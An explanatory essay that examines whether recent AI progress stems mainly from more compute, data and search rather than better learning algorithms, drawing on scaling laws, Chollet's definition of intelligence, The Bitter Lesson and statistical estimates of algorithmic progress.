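# Whether recent AI progress comes from hardware, data and search rather than better learning

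## What the claim says and what would test it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, leading AI systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts and answer PhD-level science questions about as well as specialists. They could do none of this reliably three years earlier, when ChatGPT launched.

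Researchers disagree about what caused recent AI progress. One view is that developers mostly added more computing power, more and better data, and more trial and error to learning methods that have changed little and still need vastly more examples than a person does. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, gave the current version of this view in June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argued that training data have clearly become broader and better, but that it is unclear whether models now learn from fewer examples. Others reply that learning methods have improved a great deal, or that nobody can cleanly separate the methods from what goes into them.

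The idea predates today's systems. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a thought experiment in the discussion under *Brains and backprop*, a post about whether AI still lacks some "secret sauce" that the brain has. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, would get near the state of the art within three years.

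### The basic terms

Nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, the network produces a prediction, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning algorithm is the network's design plus this training procedure, but not the data. Most current models share one design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw more on the relevant parts of its input.

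Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Hardware matters to the argument because faster, cheaper or more numerous chips supply more compute. Data are whatever the model learns from, mostly text, and are counted in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Search means generating many candidates, such as chess moves or lines of reasoning, and comparing them. Developers use search while making a model and also while the finished model runs, and the second use is called run-time search.

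Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples, people's ratings or scored tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024) named one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and applied it to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pretraining.

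Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Adaptation is improvement at a task through experience gained after training, whether or not the weights change.

### Three claims that come apart

People who say that AI progress is "just scale" may mean any of these:

- The inputs claim: most of the recent gain came from more compute, data and search, rather than from better learning algorithms.
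- The efficiency claim: sample efficiency has hardly improved.
- The ceiling claim: the present approach therefore cannot reach human-like learning.

The statistical study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers a strong recent statement of the inputs claim, attributing advances at the frontier primarily to training compute. Below the frontier, however, it finds that shared and private technical improvements reduced the compute needed for modest levels of capability by factors of up to 8,000.

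Even if the inputs claim is true, sample efficiency may have risen, because more compute allows larger networks, which generally need fewer examples than smaller ones of the same design to reach the same error. Adaptation may have improved as well. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much AI agents, models that act through software over many steps, improved on 18 tasks in two hours of work. The improvement was roughly eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into new best results, so more frequent attempts do not explain the trend. An agent that starts out knowing more about a task may also improve faster, so these results do not measure learning ability alone. Still, results like these could be consistent with the inputs claim and count against a broad version of the efficiency claim.

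The efficiency claim can also hold where the inputs claim fails. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much as more compute to progress in image recognition. But those algorithms mostly saved compute, and the study found no discernible saving in data. A field can therefore make real algorithmic progress while its learners still need as many examples as before.

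The weak point of the ceiling claim is the step from inefficient learning to a limit on progress. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reply from 2026, attributes much of the gap to what a learner already knows when it starts. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people. If that is right, the poor performance of a network that starts from nothing does not prove that similar algorithms would still perform poorly with larger networks and richer starting knowledge. The post's author concedes in the discussion below it that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. An AI that learns inefficiently might also, after hugely expensive training, do AI research and find a better learning algorithm. Patel describes this as the laboratories' plan and leaves open whether it would work.

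How far the ceiling claim holds depends on what "human-like" must include. One commenter under the same post expects larger models and reinforcement learning to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, despite poor sample efficiency. They also expect it to remain "hobbled" and slow to learn deep skills unless someone makes a further breakthrough. The commenter therefore accepts much of the point about learning while still predicting great capability.

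### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Rising test scores are limited evidence of better learning, for a reason François Chollet gave in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and identifies intelligence with that efficiency. By this definition, if two systems have the same built-in knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither they nor their makers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

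An engineer can raise skill without improving this efficiency, and Chollet names two ways to do so. One is to build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The other is to add training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. The table can handle only situations close to those it has stored, and adding data doesn't increase how far it can generalise from each one. But where a simulator can produce unlimited data, as for a video game, the engineer can store enough situations for the table to play at any desired level. Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100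 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet also gave a formula for how far a test departs from the training. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t to start from. Let T be the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations, and S the shortest one that reaches the required skill in the test. Then

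generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S).

The value is near 0 when the training solution already does almost everything required, and near 1 when the learner must work out almost everything from scratch. No procedure can compute H in general, so nobody can look up the value for a real test. The formula defines the quantity that is missing from a test score. A model may score well because it learns efficiently, or because its training left little to work out.

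Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that the ordinary notion reduces to it. That dispute matters little here, because the efficiency claim is about sample efficiency, whether or not we call that intelligence.

A harder question is whether the learner is the training procedure or the trained model. Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network, with its weights fixed, as a "skill program" that the system produces. This description suits a network that plays one game but suits a language model badly, because a language model with fixed weights can still pick up a new task from examples in its input, an ability known as in-context learning. Efficiency therefore has to be measured separately for pretraining, which uses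 trillions of tokens, and for the resulting model, which may need only a handful of examples for a new task. Patel's doubt concerns training, while people who see great progress in learning often have the trained model in mind, so some of the disagreement comes from talking about different things. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's paper, test the trained model.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" supports

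*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by a founder of reinforcement learning, is the text most often cited for the power of scale. It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, deep, massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search combined with learning through self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models displaced methods based on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then displaced much of the human knowledge that remained. Computer vision also moved from hand-built knowledge to general methods.

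This supports the inputs claim up to a point, because none of these victories would have happened when they did without cheaper computation. But Sutton's lesson is about which methods to choose. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and in each of his cases somebody had to replace a method that could not use more compute with one that could. The essay could fairly be cited for the importance of learning algorithms. It does not discuss sample efficiency. A general method that needs a million times more examples than a child would count as a success by its standard, provided the method gets them.

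At the end of the essay, Sutton also says he wants agents "that can discover like we can", instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. He applied this to language models in a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He objected that a language model has no goal in the world and does not change when events surprise it. Patel answered that developers could start with imitation of human text and then add learning from experience. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

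Sutton's version of the ceiling claim therefore does not depend on the efficiency claim. Even a model that learned from very little text would fail his test if it stopped learning once people began to use it. He has since co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investor Sequoia Capital, gives his estimate that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

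### Cases that fit no single category

The inputs claim assumes that one can sort each improvement into inputs or learning. Several of the most important improvements resist this.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can train a model on a problem it solves only once in a thousand attempts. The developer has the model make 5,000 attempts, a checker accepts the five or so that succeed, and training makes attempts like those more likely. Afterwards the model may solve such problems on the first try. The method uses compute to generate the attempts, search to find the successful ones, which become data, and a learning algorithm to change the weights, so sources classify it differently. Patel's essay treats it as a kind of synthetic data generation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts the first reasoning models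 as software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, puts the method among algorithmic changes that nobody can really express as a gain in efficiency.

Researchers also disagree about what the training adds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one view, that training only brings out abilities the model already had, because a solution that never turns up among the attempts earns no reward. The paper supports the opposing view, that practice at solvable small steps can make possible long chains of reasoning that the original model did not produce. This could work because success rates multiply across steps. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds in about 60%. Whether that is a new ability or an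 old one made reliable is partly a matter of definition. Testing the efficiency claim requires knowing how many problems the model had to practise on, which neither view establishes.

It is also hard to say how much progress to credit to the transformer, a learning algorithm whose advantage grows with compute. In an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP matched an LSTM, the older design it replaced, trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the factor was 26. If a laboratory moves from the LSTM at the smaller budget to the transformer at the larger one, its compute grows 30-fold, and an LSTM would need 780 times the original compute to match the result (30 × 26). The change of design accounts for a factor of 6.3, or 28% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, if the laboratory makes it before adding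 compute, and a factor of 26, or 49%, if it adds the compute first.

Neither figure is wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu handle this dependence on order by averaging over all the orders, a rule economists call the Shapley value, which would give about 38% here. The average is a fair convention for dividing credit, but it does not reveal a true share, because part of the gain exists only when both changes are present. At very small scales the advantage can even vanish. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a test in which a miniature transformer for images performed poorly when it had only the compute of a 1989 network.

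Sources classify data filtering differently. A developer trains a small classifier to tell useful web pages from poor ones, runs it over billions of pages, and trains the main model on those that pass. The main learning algorithm stays the same, so *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts filtering as data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists careful data selection among "data-centric" techniques. Epoch AI counts it as software because it lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Whether filtering improves sample efficiency depends on which pages are counted. The main model needs fewer examples, but the saving may disappear if the count includes the pages the classifier had to read.

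Even hardware gains can be hard to separate from algorithmic ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a hypothetical company that runs its chips at 60% of their rated speed and then buys more of them. Traffic between the chips lowers the figure to 40%, and better programming restores it to 60%. One could count the programming as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but also counting the new chips at full value would count the same improvement twice.

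### What each kind of evidence can test

Because of these cases, any single percentage for "inputs" depends on the counting rule as well as the facts. The efficiency claim is easier to test, provided the tester defines what counts as an example and specifies whether the learner is the training procedure or the trained model. The ceiling claim is the hardest to test. A single system built with present methods that learned as people do would refute it, but the failure to build one so far does not prove that those methods cannot succeed.

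| Kind of evidence | What it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws: formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute | Efficiency claim: how far greater size alone reduces the need for data | Each formula describes the design and data behind it |
| Statistical studies of past models | Inputs claim | They usually merge better data with better algorithms |
| Retraining of old and new designs under equal conditions | Inputs claim; also the efficiency claim where the amount of data is equal | Most runs are far smaller than frontier training |
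| New training data with a fixed design | Inputs claim: the part that data explain | Silent on whether the learning algorithm improved |
| Tests with search removed | Inputs claim: the part that search explains | Search during training leaves its results in the weights |
| Training on limited data | Efficiency claim, most directly | Small models may not stand for large ones |
| Comparisons with people | Efficiency claim: the size of the remaining gap | The answer depends on what counts as human experience |
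| Tests on unfamiliar tasks | Efficiency claim for the trained model; success also weakens the ceiling claim | Developers may have trained on similar tasks |
| The way current systems are built and updated | Ceiling claim: whether systems keep what they learn in use | Present practice does not fix what the approach could do |

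## What scaling laws say about compute, data and learning

The best-known scaling law is the "Chinchilla" law, published by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

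L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and would remain even if training were perfect. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, loss falls slowly as models and datasets grow, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

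### Where a better learning algorithm would show up

A better algorithm could change the formula in two ways. The first is to multiply the effective model size or data by a constant. If a new method learns as much from each token as the old one did from two, it halves the data needed at every scale. In the formula, this is equivalent to doubling D or lowering B by about 18%. Even a method that needed a thousandth of the data would make B only about seven times smaller.

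The other way is a larger exponent, which makes the saving grow with scale. Suppose two methods have equal data terms at a billion tokens, but b is 0.28 for the old method and 0.35 for the new one. The new method needs a quarter of the old one's data where the old one uses a trillion tokens, and a sixteenth where the old one uses a thousand trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to raise both exponents. They also cited theory that the data term can fall no faster than 1/D^0.5 for this kind of training, so b had some room to rise.

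Changing the learning algorithm does not necessarily change the scaling exponents. Diffusion language models refine many tokens at once instead of generating them one after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports scaling exponents for them similar to those of ordinary language models. But for a given amount of compute, they did best with a smaller model and 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla law recommends, so the difference was mainly in the constants.

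### How much data a larger model can save

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel uses a calculation based on the Chinchilla law to argue that models cannot reach human sample efficiency just by making them much larger, even though larger models need less data to reach the same loss.

1. Start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one that splits its compute between size and data in the best way. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so at fixed compute a 1% larger model must make do with 1% less data. That lowers the size term by a% and raises the data term by b%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so the size term equals b/a times the data term. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that is 0.82 times.
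2. Let the number of parameters go to infinity. The size term disappears.
3. Now cut the data until the loss is back where it started. The data term can grow to 1 + b/a times its old value, here 1.82 times, because it has taken over the share of the size term.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^b, so the data can shrink by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). That is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. The result doesn't depend on the constants A, B and E or on the scale of the starting model. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in model size, which cuts the data needed by a factor of 3.7. Patel considers the objection that the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters. By the same formula, 20 times more parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5, but he estimates the human advantage at thousands to millions.

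He concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". This may be right, but that curve need not be steeper, since a learner with the same exponents and a much smaller B would also be on a different curve.

### Checking the numbers

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the original fit. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which a lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed. The published fit implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper and with how the team trained Chinchilla.

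The new exponents are a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, each with a standard error of 0.02. With these exponents, size alone can save a factor of about 7.1 (2.05^2.73). Moving either exponent by one standard error keeps the factor between 6.6 and 7.8.

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed a model four times its size that used the same compute. With the corrected constants, the size term in its predicted loss is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. A model with infinitely many parameters would have no size term, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with a data term of 0.157, but that would still require about 190 billion tokens.

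The formula might be wrong. Letting N go to infinity takes it far outside the range of the fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size at high compute curved away from their straight-line trend. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law matches its own data well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated in compute.

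A more specific worry is that the formula simply adds the size and data terms, as if the value of extra parameters did not depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta and found that it fails most where size and data are badly out of balance, which is exactly where the infinite-size calculation goes. They proposed

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

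where k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla law. On their own training runs, the fitted k was 0.31. For held-out runs larger than the rest in both size and data, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Even with this correction, size alone isn't enough to match people. Two models have the same loss whenever the sum inside the brackets is the same, so the four steps above still work, k drops out, and the result depends only on the fitted exponents. The table applies the calculation to several fits, including one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to C4, a dataset of web text, and two to Farseer, an earlier collection of 404 training runs.

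| Fit | a | b | Greatest data saving from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, terms added | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, terms coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
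| Videau and colleagues, own runs, terms added | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, terms coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

In both collections of runs, the more accurate formula gives the lower limit. A thousandfold saving with equal exponents would require both exponents to be about 0.1, well below any in the table. This supports Patel's claim that other constants would not change the nature of the result.

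### Where the limit does not apply

The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, but a developer may have good reason to train a smaller model on far more text than is optimal, because it costs less to run. If a model has been trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, its size term is large compared with its data term, so a larger model could save more data. With the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, the limit on that saving rises from a factor of about 7 to about 28. Much of that saving only undoes the choice of a small model, and 28 is still far from a thousand.

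A more important restriction is that every run behind the original fit used less than one full pass over its data, so D measures both how much text the model has seen and how many training steps it has taken. Some of the apparent need for more text may therefore be a need for more training. The formula can't separate the two, so it sets no limit on what a developer could gain by training repeatedly on the same text. Patel's argument rules out closing the gap with larger models alone, but using more compute in another way might still close some of it.

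The law also predicts only the loss on text similar to the training text. It has no term for how quickly a trained model learns something new.

### How pretraining changes the need for new data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much new data pretraining can save. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code. Some started from scratch, while others had been pretrained on English text and were then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a new and usually smaller dataset. The team calculated that to match a pretrained model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, a model of the same size trained from scratch would need about 1,000 times as much Python.

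Across model sizes, they found

T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38

where F is the number of characters used in fine-tuning and T is the number of extra characters of Python that pretraining was worth. The exponent on N is about twice the exponent on F, so making the model 10 times larger was worth about as much as 100 times more fine-tuning data. This is a far larger saving than the Chinchilla calculation allows, and the formula has no ceiling. The two results don't conflict, because the transfer law counts only the Python. The 24 billion characters of text used in pretraining are free.

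The hundredfold figure is so high partly because extra Python adds little. With the amount of Python held fixed, a model 10 times larger gets only 2.4 times as much benefit from pretraining (10^0.38). When the team included other programming languages in pretraining, the exponent on fine-tuning data fell to 0.096, while the exponent on model size stayed the same. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold larger model would then be worth about 9,000 times more fine-tuning data. The effect of model size hadn't changed, but the models had learned more of what they needed in pretraining, so the new examples mattered less.

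Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer to Python, and the law held only when fine-tuning data were scarce. With plentiful data, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. The team called this "ossification", since pretraining seemed to have left the weights too rigid to adapt.

Newer studies agree that pretraining saves data, but differ on how the saving grows:

- *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) studied translation and summarisation, and found that a formula that multiplies the effects of model size and fine-tuning data predicted results better than one that adds them. A multiplied formula has no ceiling like the one in Patel's calculation: each increase in size cuts the fine-tuning data needed by a further factor.
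- *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied the amount of pretraining data instead. Its formula includes a part of the error that no amount of pretraining removes and only fine-tuning data can reduce.
- *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the approach of Hernandez and colleagues to models that read heart recordings. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, most of all where the task was close to the pretraining.
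- *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports, from 300 fine-tuning runs on particle-physics data, that the benefit of pretraining increased with model size. It measured the benefit in loss, not in data saved.

For reinforcement learning, the gains from size seem to level off. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models trained on mathematical problems needed fewer examples, but that each further increase in size helped less, approaching a limit. The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, according to *Learning from Less* (2026), so the result may not carry over to much larger frontier models.

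These results weaken the efficiency claim for trained models, since larger pretrained models learn new tasks from less data. Patel replies that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while a pretrained model still needs something like the equivalent. The transfer laws can't show whether he is right, because they are based only on comparisons between models.

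Scaling laws also cannot show how much of past progress came from compute, data or better learning, because each law describes a single combination of model design, training procedure and text. To measure how much learning algorithms have improved, researchers would have to fit the law to an old method and a new one on the same text, then compare the constants and exponents. The text must be the same because better data can also change the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. Better data could therefore make a model's loss fall faster than an old scaling law predicted, even if the learning algorithm had not improved.

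## Statistical estimates from the record of past models

Researchers have rarely refitted a scaling law to an old method. More often they work from published results. They collect models with a known release date, training compute, dataset size and test score, and then fit one formula to all of them:

1. Start from a scaling law, which predicts the score from compute and data.
2. Add a term for the release date, so that the same inputs can give a better score in a later year.
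3. Find the values that fit the record best. One of them measures how much extra compute improves the score, and another how much an extra year does.
4. Divide the effect of a year by the effect of compute. This converts a year of unexplained improvement into the amount of compute that would have produced it.

The result is usually called algorithmic progress, though it includes any improvement over time that the formula omits, such as better data. The division in the last step is also a weak point, because if the fit understates the effect of compute, the same yearly improvement will look like more algorithmic progress.

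### Image recognition and the Shapley value

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown took a simpler approach in 2020. They measured how much compute each later design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet was the network that led image recognition in 2012. According to Epoch AI, they rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

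The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the chosen accuracy level. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.7 months. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but it might need vastly more to reach a hard one, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to the new design.

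Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a fixed target by fitting a formula to about a hundred ImageNet models:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × ln(images)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. Each year adds 0.159 to C, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8, so better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every eight months. Averaged over many resamplings of the data, the doubling time is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

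They divided the credit for a gain between compute, data and algorithms using the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. For example, their formula predicts that accuracy would rise from 61% to 87% for a model from 2020 with 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and 100 times its images. Compute accounts for 55% of that rise if it is added first, but 22% if it is added last, because better methods and more data have by then removed most of the errors. The average over all six orders is 39% for compute, 51% for algorithms and 10% for data.

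The split varied widely across real pairs of models. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger network. Epoch AI summarizes the split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and could use 231 of them. Each model's score measured how well it predicted Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They modified the Chinchilla law so that effective model size and data grew exponentially with the release date. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten versions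 that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions can be compared using logarithms. A million is 6 powers of ten and 22,000 is 4.34, so compute accounts for 6 / 10.34, or 58%, and algorithms for 42%. If compute had grown ten-million-fold, the shares would be 62% and 38%.

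The uncertainty about algorithms matters more. Over nine years, a halving time of 4.5 months gives a 17-million-fold gain, and one of 14.3 months gives a 190-fold gain. If compute grew a million-fold, algorithms would then account for between 27% and 55% of the progress. Ho and colleagues also warn that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Hardly anyone trained language models with huge amounts of compute in 2014, so the estimated gain is an extrapolation. The estimate also assumes that each improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, which experiments on old and new designs contradict.

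Their Shapley analysis instead estimates how much each factor contributed to the fall in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from one particular model to another. By that measure, scaling up models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains.

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 5% | 36% |
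| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 1% | 9% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues favor the explanation that developers began to increase compute so quickly that it grew faster than everything else. They don't think innovation slowed, because when they let the rate of algorithmic progress change at the start of a given year, they found slightly faster progress after 2018. They also estimated that the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 over earlier designs, with an interval of 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly a fifth of all algorithmic progress over the nine years.

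The last column of the table attributes nearly all the algorithmic gain to better use of data, which at face value counts against the efficiency claim. Erdil and Besiroglu had found the opposite in image recognition. But the formula doesn't separate better use of data from better data. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called the result weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters.

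Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner comparison because agents practice in the same standard environments throughout, so better data can't easily explain their progress. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Florian Dorner, who used published training curves from Atari games and simulated physics tasks. Dorner found that the amount of practice the best methods needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Sample efficiency therefore improved, although each agent learned only a single narrow task.

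### How laboratories' choices bias the estimates

All these fits assume that everyone had equally good methods at any given time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that this is plainly false, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

The direction of the bias depends on whether laboratories with better methods use more data or less. If they use more, their models are better for two reasons, but the record shows only the data, so the fit overstates what data contribute. Dividing by a number that is too large then understates algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if a laboratory with better methods stops scaling early because it is already ahead, while its rivals make up for poor methods by scaling further. Whitfill thinks both cases are plausible. In his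 simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

As a first check, he compared estimates of the data exponent in the scaling law. Controlled experiments, which keep the method the same, give about 0.37, while the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. If selection explained the whole gap, the study's rate of algorithmic progress would be about nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to a threefold one and raise compute's share of the total from 58% to 93%.

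Much of the gap has a more innocent explanation, which is that Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, the E of the Chinchilla law. A given improvement is a smaller fraction of the total loss than of the reducible part, so leaving out E makes the fitted exponent smaller. It also shrinks the effect of a year in about the same proportion, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. Ho and colleagues checked versions that included E and found similar halving times. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a rough first pass. His general objection still stands, since more data about past models would not remove this kind of bias. He recommends experiments that vary compute or methods independently.

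### Estimates since 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) partly answers Whitfill. It estimates the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe, rather than from all laboratories at once.

First they needed a measure that would last, because models soon reach the top of any single test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Each model gets a capability number and each test a difficulty, and a model that exactly matches a test's difficulty should score 50%. Then they assumed that

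capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. In three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The first two Llama generations gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, and rates of 5 and 4 times a year. Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. They also report that the total capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year. Better methods and data, at 0.3, would then account for a little over half of progress at the frontier, but the uncertainty in k allows a share from about a fifth to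 nine-tenths.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated how quickly latecomers can catch up, measured by the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. For each of a series of levels, it followed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author settled on about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

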